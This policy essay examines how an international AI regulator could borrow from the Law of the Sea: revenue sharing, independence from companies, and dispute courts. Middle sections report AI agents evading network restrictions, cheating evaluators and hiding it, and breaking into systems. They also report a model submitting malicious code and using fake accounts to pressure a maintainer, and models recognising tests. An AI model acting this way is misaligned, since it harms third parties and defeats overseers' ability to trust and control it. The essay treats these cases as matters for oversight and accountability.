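UNCLOS has another sharing rule that would suit AI better. Under Article 82, a coastal state must pay when companies extract oil, gas or other minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from its coast. The state has exclusive rights to these resources and issues the licences itself. It pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site, 1 per cent of the value or volume in the sixth year, and one percentage point more each year until the twelfth, when the rate reaches 7 per cent and stays there. The ISA distributes the money to the convention's members, with special attention to the least developed and landlocked countries.

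Article 82's main attraction for AI is that, as Cooper notes, it falls outside the common heritage regime. If states copied the rules for the Area, they would have to treat AI models as belonging to humankind, or at least let an international body decide who may build them. Under a version of Article 82, they would keep control of the activity and only have to promise a payment on it. Governments could collect the money through their existing tax systems, and an international body would only have to audit the figures.

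Suppose an AI service earns a constant $10 billion a year and its home state pays on the Article 82 schedule.

| Year of service | Rate | Payment | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | 1% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 7 | 2% | $200 million | $300 million |
| 8 | 3% | $300 million | $600 million |
| 9 | 4% | $400 million | $1 billion |
| 10 | 5% | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
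| 11 | 6% | $600 million | $2.1 billion |
| 12 | 7% | $700 million | $2.8 billion |

By year twelve, this one service would pay about seven times as much as an average mine in the MIT model. Each country's share would still depend heavily on the formula. If states divided $700 million using the ISA's method, India would get about $114 million and Fiji about $81,000. An equal split among 171 states would give each about $4.1 million.

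The schedule would need several changes. An oil field may produce for decades, while developers often replace a model within a year. If each new model counted as a new site, the five free years would never end. The five years would have to start when a developer launched its first commercial service, so the home states of established companies would also begin paying sooner.

Revenue is also a poor measure of some AI production. A company that gives away a model's weights may earn nothing from them, and one that uses a model only for its own research has no sales from it. A treaty could add a charge on large amounts of computing power, though unsuccessful projects would have to pay it as well as profitable ones.

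Article 82 of UNCLOS exempts a developing country from paying on a mineral if it imports more of that mineral than it exports. A similar exemption could protect young AI industries in poor countries. But UNCLOS doesn't define "developing state", so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide in advance whether China qualified.

The bargain behind Article 82 is harder to reproduce for AI. Some states wanted exclusive rights to their entire continental shelf, while others wanted those rights to stop at 200 nautical miles. The first group agreed to make payments as part of a compromise that recognised their wider claim. Nobody disputes that the United States may regulate and tax a data centre in Texas, so it would need another reason to pay, such as other countries' acceptance of safety rules.

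### Genetic data as a precedent for software

Minerals and oil are at least easy to count. Genetic data is as easy to copy as software. UN members adopted an agreement in 2023 that covers genetic material from the high seas and the deep seabed, along with digital sequence information, roughly the recorded order of the letters in an organism's DNA. (The agreement itself doesn't define the term. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Overview of Elements* (2026) explains that negotiators had no internationally recognised definition to use.)

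Before a research ship collects a deep-sea sponge, the *Agreement under UN Convention on Law of the Sea* (2023) requires the responsible government to notify an international information system, normally six months ahead. The system issues an identifier for the batch of samples. Within a year of collection, the government must report where researchers are keeping the samples and the sequence data. If a company later develops a drug from them, its government must report the resulting patents and products, and sales figures if available. Users must also put the material and data in publicly accessible collections within three years of starting to use them, though the collections may set reasonable conditions on access.

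The agreement doesn't yet specify what the maker of the drug would owe. Its members will choose among options that include a percentage of sales, payments when a product reaches certain milestones, and a fee based on a country's overall level of activity. If they cannot reach consensus, a three-quarters majority can decide. In the meantime, on top of their contributions to the agreement's budget, developed countries must pay half that amount into a special fund. A country that contributes $2 million to the budget would therefore pay another $1 million into the fund, whether or not any of its companies had sold a product.

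The interim payments are a clever way to deal with information that anyone can copy, because they don't depend on the identifiers that may help to trace where a product came from. An AI treaty could likewise charge states according to the total computing power or AI revenue on their territory, without having to follow each copy of a model.

An AI treaty could apply the rule on public collections to safety tests and scientific datasets. It would have to exclude the weights of frontier models, because publishing them is far more dangerous than publishing the genome of a sea sponge.

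The agreement has attracted members quickly but has barely been put into practice. It entered into force on 17 January 2026, and the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) reports that it had 100 parties by 23 September. Walters (2026), in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*, counted more than 100 in late November. The parties will hold their first conference in New York in January 2027. Countries have therefore been willing to join before knowing how much money they will get, but it is too early to know whether companies will report honestly or how much will finally be paid.

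### What an AI body could share

Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI differ in what they would distribute. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a global fund that would accept money and contributions in kind, and help countries obtain computing power and datasets. Khong and Su Wai Mon propose using open licences to share parts of the technology itself.

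| What states share | Main cost | Security risk | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The levy | Low, unless it pays for chips outside the treaty's rules | Only future payments |
| Computing power in a supervised data centre | Chips, buildings and electricity | Moderate, because users could train a dangerous model | Yes |
| Access to a model that the developer hosts | Chip time for every answer | Moderate, depending on the model and its safeguards | Yes |
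| Model weights | Lost sales; copying is cheap | High for frontier models | No |
| Training for people | Teachers, grants and salaries | Low for general skills and safety testing, higher for frontier methods | No |

Money is the most flexible benefit to share, since a country can spend it on hospitals if it needs them more than AI. But it gives the country no say over the technology and no experience with it. The Windfall Clause also might never pay anything, because it applies only to profits so large that no company might ever earn them.

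Shared computing power would help universities and companies that cannot afford their own. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would have cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, before buildings and electricity, so the $700 million payment in the example could have bought more than 20,000. But Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits a training run to 10^24 operations, and on its assumptions 10,000 chips could carry out that many in about 28 hours, so a data centre built to help poorer countries would need the same inspections as any other.

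Access to a hosted model is cheaper to set up because the developer already has the chips. Article 82 allows contributions in kind, and an AI treaty could similarly let states pay part of their levy in free or discounted use. The developer could also watch for misuse and block dangerous requests. The drawback is that users would depend on the developer and its government. A hospital that built its services on a foreign model would be in trouble if the developer raised its prices or the government cut off access.

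Training is probably the best value for most countries. International Seabed Authority contractors already have to train people from developing countries, and an AI treaty could require developers to do the same. Engineers trained to test models could check safety claims for their own governments. Some would leave for better-paid jobs abroad, so the programmes would also need to fund posts at home.

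Transferring model weights or frontier training methods would give countries the most independence and be the hardest to reverse. The 1982 Law of the Sea rules are a bad precedent because they covered mining equipment, which is much harder to copy than weights or training methods.

### Investment and the price of membership

The usual objection is that companies won't take expensive risks if they have to share the results. In *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined?*, Bird (2025) raises the same issue about resources in space and on the seabed: "why bother taking the risk to explore it in the first place?" AI developers might invest less, or move to countries outside the treaty.

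A 7 per cent levy on revenue could be heavy. If the service in the example made a profit of $1 billion on its $10 billion of sales, the $700 million levy would take 70 per cent of that profit. A developer with the same sales would owe the same amount even if it were losing money. The five free years would help new companies, but established ones would still have to pay in bad years.

Governments could avoid most of this harm. Article 82 makes the state responsible for the payment, so the state could charge the company only part of it and cover the rest from general taxation. States could also tax AI services where the customers are. A developer could not avoid this tax by moving its headquarters or data centres, because it would still owe money on sales in every member country. This would work best if the treaty included the largest markets.

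The objection to forced transfer is much stronger. President Reagan named compulsory technology transfer among his objections to the Law of the Sea treaty in 1982, and the 1994 agreement removed the requirement to win over industrialised countries. Forced transfer of AI technology would also increase the danger that an AI treaty was supposed to reduce. A developer that expected to hand over its best methods would have a reason to hide them, which would make inspection harder.

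Supporters of sharing reply that poorer countries have no other reason to join. This is partly right. Poorer countries have a reason to want frontier AI to be safe, but they could benefit from other countries' precautions without joining. Membership would bring duties, and might stop them from attracting data centres by offering looser rules.

The membership of UNCLOS doesn't show that promises of revenue are enough to make countries join, because the convention also gave coastal states control over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from their shores. For many of them, that was worth far more than a share of the Area. An AI treaty would have nothing comparable to offer, so its benefits would have to arrive sooner than the ISA's.

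The benefits would not have to be equal for every country. A state with no big data centres and no plans to build any would give up very little by joining, while a state with cheap electricity and ambitions to host developers would give up more and could do more damage by staying out. The International Seabed Authority's formula is based only on population and income, so it would not account for this difference. Under an AI treaty, every poorer member could receive a modest payment, and those that accepted inspections of their data centres could also receive extra computing power.

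Training and hosted access would make sensible first steps, because developers could provide them in the treaty's first year. The levy could build up more slowly. The treaty would also need a rule on who could cut off a member's access. If the developer's government decided, poorer countries would still depend on one foreign government despite having joined an international body. The body itself should decide, on published grounds, except when a developer has to stop an immediate danger.

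## Keeping the body independent of AI companies

A body that could refuse licences, inspect data centres and cut off access to models would make decisions worth billions of dollars to a few companies, and those companies would try to influence it. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the usual outcome, because an industry will fight hard over a rule that could ruin it, while each member of the public loses too little to bother fighting back.

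Creating the body by treaty and keeping companies off its council would not guarantee its independence. States would also have to protect its funding, appointments, information and technical expertise, because a company can gain influence through any of these without a vote.

Funding is a problem if it comes from the activity the body may have to stop. If five developers each covered a fifth of the body's costs through licence fees, refusing one of them a licence would cut its income by 20 per cent. A company can also lobby governments to choose a sympathetic director, but it may gain more from being the place where the body's junior staff hope to work next. Control of information gives a company influence even if it never lies, since it can decide which tests to run and which results to hand over. If the body had every result but employed nobody able to interpret them, it would have to ask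 the company's own engineers what they meant.

### The seabed authority and its contractors

Only states vote at the ISA, but contractors can still influence it. They pay $500,000 to apply to explore for nodules, then an annual charge. Once mining begins, royalties from one mine could cover the ISA's whole budget, and members could stop contributing. *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, a study from the Norwegian anti-corruption research centre U4, warns that this gives the organisation and its members a reason to favour mining. This incentive has not yet led to any mining permits, but it will be harder to resist once royalties pay the ISA's staff.

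UNCLOS forbids members of the Legal and Technical Commission, which reviews applications, to have any financial interest in seabed mining. But U4 reports that contractors have employed some of them, apparently without consequences, and that in 2022 the president of the Council was also the head officer of a contractor. Few people know much about deep-sea mining, so the same experts move between the Secretariat, national delegations and companies.

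The Commission meets in private and publishes only brief reports. Often even the Council does not see contractors' reports on their own compliance. U4 accepts that closed meetings can protect Commission members from political pressure. But the Council cannot easily overrule the Commission, so the most important discussion takes place in meetings closed to outsiders. The ISA has 37 staff, and its members are still discussing whether to hire inspectors.

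Journalists have also published allegations about the ISA's leadership under Michael Lodge, the British lawyer who was Secretary-General from 2017 to 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022) reported that auditors and senior staff had raised concerns about financial controls. A lawyer for the ISA disputed the findings. Two years later, when Lodge was seeking a third term, the New York Times reported claims that officials had misused agency funds, that somebody might have paid to secure votes, and that his rival, Leticia Carvalho of Brazil, might have been offered a job in exchange for withdrawing (reprinted in The Star as *Nasty fight over seabed agency leadership*, 2024).

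Lodge denied misusing funds or trying to influence the election improperly. He dismissed the claims as "rumors, gossip and hearsay" in a statement carried by the Pacific news service PINA. The International Seabed Authority also objected, in its *Statement of the ISA Secretariat in response to the New York Times* (2024), that someone had given the media confidential information about its personnel.

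Carvalho won the election by 79 votes to 34. She supported an investigation into Lodge's dealings with contractors, according to E&E News' *Seabed mining leader vows to investigate predecessor*. But U4 found no sign of an independent investigation and no mechanism for holding one. The ISA is not a UN agency, so the UN's oversight offices have no authority over it, and it has no whistle-blowing procedure. As a result, nobody has proved the allegations or cleared the accused, which is unfair to Lodge if he did nothing wrong.

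### Promoting and policing nuclear energy

The IAEA depends much less on industry for money, because its member states fund its regular budget according to an agreed scale. But the same Director General and Board oversee both the promotion of nuclear energy and the inspections, so the agency may have to accuse a country of cheating after spending years helping it build up its nuclear industry.

The United States once combined similar roles in its Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that the commission put promotion first. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

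The IAEA's conflict is milder than the American commission's was, because its inspectors look for diverted material and a company selling electricity has no interest in diverting any. But with frontier AI, the system that earns the money may also pose the danger, so an official under pressure to spread AI quickly would have a direct reason to approve it. If an AI body provides poorer countries with computing power and access to models, it should do so through a separate department with its own director and budget and no say over licences.

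### The UN's scientific panel on AI

States have already tried to set up an AI body that industry would not control. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and none can work for the UN. More than 2,600 people applied. Guterres explains in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 people, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

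Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that governments argued over how independent the UN's AI panel should be of them, but widely agreed on protecting it from big technology companies. Even so, he counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, as well as a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Four of the 40 members cannot control the panel, and they know things about the industry that a professor may not.

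Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, both when they are candidates and throughout their term. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures. By contrast, the European Commission (2025) promised to put the declarations of its own scientific panel on AI online. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, add that the UN panel names its donors but doesn't reveal how much they gave or on what conditions. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The critics stress that this is not evidence of capture. (Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it had received an Omidyar grant too.)

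In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Publishing every member's interests would let readers judge such ties. Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee and rules on when members must step aside. This seems right, since disclosure alone doesn't stop members with conflicts from taking part.

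The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a shorter brief on AI agents in September. Its first full report is due in 2027, and it presents its annual reports to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the preliminary report, the panel (2026) calls the institutions that could assess AI independently "embryonic" and finds that most countries lack the expertise to evaluate frontier models. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel warns about developers assessing themselves and then relies heavily on developers' evidence. The panel could explain better how it corrects for this, but it has little choice about using the evidence, because its job is to review existing research and much of the research on frontier models comes from the companies that own them.

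The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI only advises, according to its *FAQ*, so some industry ties are easier to tolerate. Other scientists can check an adviser's published reasoning, and governments can ignore the advice. A regulator's refusal to license a developer is binding, and outsiders may never see the confidential evidence behind it. Someone with shares in a competitor might still be a useful adviser on AI in general, but should have no part in deciding whether that developer gets a licence.

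### What companies report and what outsiders find

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies and on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Hugging Face could give its own account because it was a victim. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, the public would have known only what OpenAI chose to tell METR or publish.

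Other developers then came forward. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning it conflicted with the developer's intentions, and found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar intrusions by their models.

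The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a further case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During the institute's own test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario with changes, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

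The outside test produced the more troubling evidence, because the model deceived someone and a warning did not deter it. The tests were different, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic had hidden anything, and Anthropic later called the model's conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty". But a company that reports on itself chooses which cases to investigate and when to publish, and judges its own mistakes. The institute could design the follow-up experiments and publish the results under its own name.

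Outside testers also make mistakes. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, and was lucky that no harm resulted. Independent testers need strict containment rules of their own. They also need access to the model, which a developer may refuse unless the law requires it.

Independence also affects how a regulator explains an accident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the September brief treats a failure of company oversight as a failure of the model. In their view, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal and weakly enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were predictable, and existing liability law provides grounds for action. They have a point about incentives, since a company would rather discuss its agents' mysterious behaviour than its own security. But the Independent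 International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. A regulator could hold the company responsible for poor security and still investigate why its training produced agents that cheat.

### OpenAI's request for an international regulator

Some developers have asked for international regulation. In May 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for a version of the IAEA in *Governance of superintelligence*. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. These rules would apply only above a threshold of capability or computing power, so companies and open-source projects could work below it without licences or audits.

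Many people suspect that large firms ask for rules like these because their rivals will find them harder to meet. If a licence costs $20 million in tests, lawyers and security, that is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 40 per cent for a start-up that takes in $50 million. The large firm might gladly pay if the rule kept the start-up out of the market.

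OpenAI's founders could reply that their threshold would spare small companies and apply first to OpenAI. That is a reasonable answer for start-ups that never want to build a frontier model, but one that does would face the burden of regulation just as it became a serious competitor. The proposal was also mostly about future systems, and its authors thought the risks of then-current models were comparable to those of other internet technologies. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, a law that would affect its existing products.

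A safety rule can help OpenAI and still protect the public, so states should judge it by whether it reduces the risk. They can also reduce the advantage to large firms by having the body carry out the most expensive tests itself and charge small developers less for the same review, while keeping the safety standard identical for everyone. The body should be suspicious if an established company asks for a requirement that the company already meets but cannot connect to a specific danger.

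### Ways to protect the body

Five measures would address most of these problems, though companies could find ways around each of them.

| Measure | What it protects | How a company might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions from states | Money | Lobby the governments that pay most |
| Fees set by formula | Money | Lobby for exemptions from the formula |
| Limits on moving between the body and companies | Appointments | Offer jobs that start when the limit ends |
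| A legal right of access | Information | Bury inspectors in data, or delay them in court |
| Company seats without votes | Technical skill | Persuade members who have no experts of their own |

Assessed contributions are payments that states owe under an agreed scale. On the UN's scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. If an AI body cost $300 million a year and used this scale, their shares would be $66 million and about $60 million, and either government could deprive it of about a fifth of its budget by refusing to pay.

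A levy on developers would reduce that risk. The treaty could base it on the computing power each developer controls, so a developer would owe the same amount whether or not the body approved its next model. The body's budget should be fixed in advance, with any surplus returned or saved, because otherwise the body would still gain from a bigger industry. If the levy covered half the cost, an American refusal to pay would leave a gap of $33 million instead of $66 million, which a reserve fund could cover for a year or two. Drawing on both states and companies is safer than relying entirely on either.

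U4 recommends a gap of at least 12 months before ISA staff can join a contractor, or a contractor's employees can join the ISA. An AI body should be more flexible about hiring from developers, because many of the people who understand frontier training work there and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. It could hire them immediately if they sold their shares and took no part in cases involving their former employer. It should be stricter about staff leaving to join developers, and pay them while they wait. If 30 people left each year on salaries of $400,000, paying each of them for a year would cost $12 million, or 4 per cent of the $300 million budget.

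A legal right of access would let inspectors choose their own tests, examine unreleased models and read the original logs as well as the company's summary. Developers would also have to report serious incidents by a deadline, even if nobody outside the company had noticed. Developers would reasonably worry about theft, so the most sensitive tests should take place on their premises. Test results can mislead independent inspectors too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. Inspectors would therefore need records of how models behave in ordinary use, with users' personal details removed.

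If negotiators could secure only one of these measures, it should probably be the right of access. A body with uncertain funding could still publish what it knew, but without access it would see only what developers chose to show it and might not discover that anything was wrong. It would also need enough permanent engineers to use the access.

Companies should still be able to comment on rules, because they will sometimes spot a technical mistake before anyone else. For the UN panel, the Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an industry advisory council and a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group. A regulator could give developers seats on a similar council, publish their submissions, and exclude them from discussions of their own licences. The UN and its telecommunications agency have given companies a bigger role in the separate AI for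 Good Global Commission, which Salesforce's chief executive co-chairs with the president of Rwanda, according to Common Dreams. That may be acceptable for a commission that brings people together to talk, but companies should not lead a body that decides on licences.

### Dependence on governments

Critics can object that this would free the body from companies but leave it dependent on governments. The Trump administration has already raised this concern about the UN panel. Its representative said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent (Inquirer). Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest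 involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

Governments and companies often want the same thing. Wholly state-owned entities hold most of the ISA's contracts, and U4 counts nine countries that held or sponsored contracts in 2025 while sitting on all of the ISA's advisory and decision-making bodies. A government that buys military systems from its AI developers, or expects them to drive economic growth, might defend those developers on the council more effectively than their own lobbyists could.

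A government can also act against its own developers. Tucker and colleagues describe how the US Department of Commerce used executive discretion to force Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide in June 2026, and to reverse the order after 18 days. Companies would be right to fear that an international body controlled by a few governments might treat foreign developers the same way.

A scientific panel can limit governments' influence over its work. The UN's AI panel does not need UN approval for its findings, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. A regulator cannot be as independent of governments, because it needs them to fund it, admit its inspectors and enforce its decisions. The IAEA, for example, has to let states reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones.

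States could still limit their own influence. They could appoint the director for a single long term, so that the director would not need re-election by states affected by the body's decisions. They could require the body to publish its reasons for every refusal, except for trade secrets and dangerous technical details. They could also bar a country from voting on its own developers' licences. This last rule would protect independence the most, but it would apply mainly to the United States and China, which have the least reason to accept it.

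## Settling disputes and enforcing decisions

Developers that are denied a licence will want to appeal, and countries will want to complain if they think a neighbour's developers got licences too easily. Nemitz recommended the Law of the Sea as a model partly because it has a court for such disputes. Starting a case under UNCLOS is unusually easy, but getting a powerful state to obey the ruling is much harder.

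### How UNCLOS brings states to court

International courts can normally hear a case only if both states consent. States that join UNCLOS give most of that consent in advance. Sohn explains in *Peaceful Settlement of Disputes in Ocean Conflicts* that negotiators saw the need for this early on. If each state could interpret such a complex text for itself, nobody could predict what it required.

UNCLOS's *Settlement of Disputes*, which is Part XV of the convention, requires two states in a dispute to exchange views first. If they can't settle it, either can start a case without the other's permission. Each state may choose in advance where it prefers to go:

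- the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a permanent court in Hamburg
- the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, which hears all kinds of disputes between states
- an arbitral tribunal, which the parties set up for a single case
- a special arbitral tribunal of experts, for subjects such as fishing and pollution

If the two states have chosen different options, or none, the case goes to ordinary arbitration, so neither state can avoid it by picking a court that the other has not accepted.

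The Law of the Sea Convention's rules on compulsory dispute settlement have exceptions. A coastal state doesn't have to defend many of its decisions about fish and research in its own waters. States can also opt out of cases about sea boundaries, military activities, and matters that the Security Council is handling. China, Russia, France and Britain have all opted out for military activities. They would probably want the same exception in an AI treaty, where it would cover far more because a hospital and an army can use the same model.

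But the court, rather than the state, ultimately decides what counts as military, because it rules on its own jurisdiction. In 2019, Russia claimed that its seizure of three Ukrainian naval vessels was a military matter. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea provisionally disagreed and ordered Russia to release the ships and their 24 crew members. Judges in an AI case could likewise hold that an army's use of a publicly sold model did not make the model military.

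### A court that hears companies

Only states can bring cases to the ICJ, so a company with a grievance has to persuade its government to sue. The ISA and the companies it contracts with can appear alongside states before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS, which gave the 2011 opinion on sponsoring states, according to ITLOS's *Contentious Proceedings Before the Seabed Disputes Chamber*. A contractor can sue over its contract, and an applicant can challenge a refusal. The company's sponsoring state may take part. Members of UNCLOS must enforce the Chamber's decisions as if their own highest court had made them.

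According to ITLOS's *Jurisdiction*, the Chamber can't rule on how the ISA uses its discretion or declare the ISA's regulations invalid. If a company and the ISA disagree about a contract, either can insist on commercial arbitration, but the arbitrators must refer questions about seabed law to the Chamber.

The Chamber received its first contested case in June 2026, when two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, sued the ISA. The ISA had asked whether they were involved in mining outside the convention. They complained that it had singled them out without explaining its criteria or giving them a chance to respond, and they wanted the Chamber to suspend the inquiry.

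In *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Nauru company's case, the eleven ITLOS judges unanimously let the inquiry continue but ordered the ISA to explain its procedures and questions and give the company reasonable time to answer. The ISA had argued that asking questions was at its own discretion. The judges held that they could review whether the ISA was following a fair procedure without deciding for it whether the company had broken its contract. Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, thinks this is the most important part of the order. The judges could still change their minds about jurisdiction when they hear the full case.

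An AI body would need a court like this. Developers could challenge a refusal meant to favour a foreign rival, and would have less reason to ask their governments to fight the body for them. But they could also sue to slow it down. Rozas Porras (2026), in *Can a Private Company Litigate the Common Heritage of Mankind?*, worries that repeated procedural claims could turn the ISA's public duty into something more like a commercial relationship with its contractors, and notes that humankind, which is supposed to benefit from the seabed, is not represented in court. An AI treaty could reduce both problems by keeping a refusal in force while the developer appealed, and by letting outside experts and affected communities submit evidence.

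### The South China Sea and the *Libertad*

The Philippines began an arbitration against China over the South China Sea in January 2013. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty, which UNCLOS doesn't cover, and sea boundaries, on which it had opted out of compulsory arbitration in 2006. The case went ahead because under UNCLOS a state can't stop an arbitration by staying away. The five arbitrators decided that they could rule on most of the Philippine claims without drawing a boundary.

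On 12 July 2016 the arbitral tribunal held that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources beyond what UNCLOS gave it. The tribunal also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration and by building on Mischief Reef. The award was final and binding on both countries, but China called it "null and void" and kept its bases. Chinese coast guard ships have since used water cannon against Philippine vessels.

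An earlier case went differently. In October 2012 a court in Ghana detained an Argentine navy training ship, the ARA *Libertad*, at the request of an investment fund that held unpaid Argentine debt. On 14 November Argentina asked ITLOS for an urgent order to release the ship. The judges granted it on 15 December, and the ship sailed four days later.

Both rulings were legally binding, and no international police force could enforce either one. But Ghana lost very little by obeying, and the order gave its government a good reason to overrule a local court. To comply, China would have had to give up military positions and claims that its leaders had defended for decades. Russia's response to the 2019 order fell between the two. It returned the Ukrainian sailors in a prisoner exchange more than three months later and the ships in November, so it is hard to know how much the order contributed.

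Nemitz's "fairly well" reasonably describes how the system handles disputes like Ghana's. An AI court could probably settle arguments about fees, inspection procedures or a small developer's licence. An order to the United States or China to stop training a model that it considered vital to its security would be much more like the South China Sea award, which China rejected.

### What states already owe their neighbours

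States have some duties to prevent harm from AI even without a new treaty. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings about AI call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. An article from the legal site Just Security argues that much of the necessary law already exists, because most international rules are general enough to cover new technologies. Another Just Security article, on AI agents, concludes that states "arguably" have a duty to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy agents on their territory.

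This duty comes from older cases about physical harm. In 1941, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in the United States. In 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court applied similar reasoning to climate change in July 2025, when it advised that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate.

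For AI, the duty would fall on the government. A company's actions don't normally count as the state's own, but the state can be at fault for supervising the company badly. A careful government would assess the risks of a dangerous model before allowing its release, monitor the developer, and warn other countries if something went wrong. The UN's International Law Commission set out roughly these steps in 2001 for hazardous activities such as running a chemical plant.

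The existing duty only arguably covers AI, however. The commission's rules cover only harm through physical consequences, so they would fit a model that caused an explosion at a foreign factory better than one that emptied foreign bank accounts. AI can also cause harm through a user in a third country, which makes it harder to blame the state where the developer is based. And a state that suffers harm may have nowhere to sue, since neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. So an AI treaty would be useful even if it only spelled out the existing duty and gave a court power to apply it.

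### A dispute over an unsafe model

Suppose countries A and B have both joined an AI treaty with the same dispute rules as UNCLOS. A's regulator approves a new model for release. B's security agency believes the model can help users shut down water-treatment plants and that the regulator ignored a failed safety test.

Under rules copied from Part XV of the Law of the Sea Convention, country B could sue country A but not the developer. A water company in B could not sue the developer in the same court either, although both B and the company might try national courts. If the treaty made safety a duty owed to every member, a third country could also sue A, which would help if B depended on A's AI services and was afraid to complain. The ICJ accepted this principle for genocide when it allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya.

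B would have to prove both that the model was dangerous and that A failed in its duty. Under the due diligence standard of the 2011 opinion, A would have a good defence if its regulator had run sensible tests that did not reveal the danger. The treaty could make it easier to judge whether A failed in its duty by forbidding the release of models that fail certain tests. Industry standards might also help. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in American courts, which judge negligence by reasonable practice, even if most companies do less.

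Another option is strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they were careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* recommends it for advanced AI, and Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, compares frontier development to blasting and handling toxic chemicals. Under space law, a country that launches a satellite is already strictly liable for any damage it does on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. With strict liability, claimants would not have to prove negligence, but they would receive compensation only after the damage.

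Most of the evidence would be in A. B would want the regulator's file, the raw test results and the developer's internal messages. As the Future of Life Institute writes, "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Even the developer may not know what happened. Tech Policy Press reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise its model was involved in this year's breaches.

Judges can partly work around a lack of direct evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ allowed Britain to rely more on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where direct proof would be found. UNCLOS also lets a court appoint at least two technical experts to sit with the judges, without a vote. Neither would be as good as an international body's own tests of the AI model.

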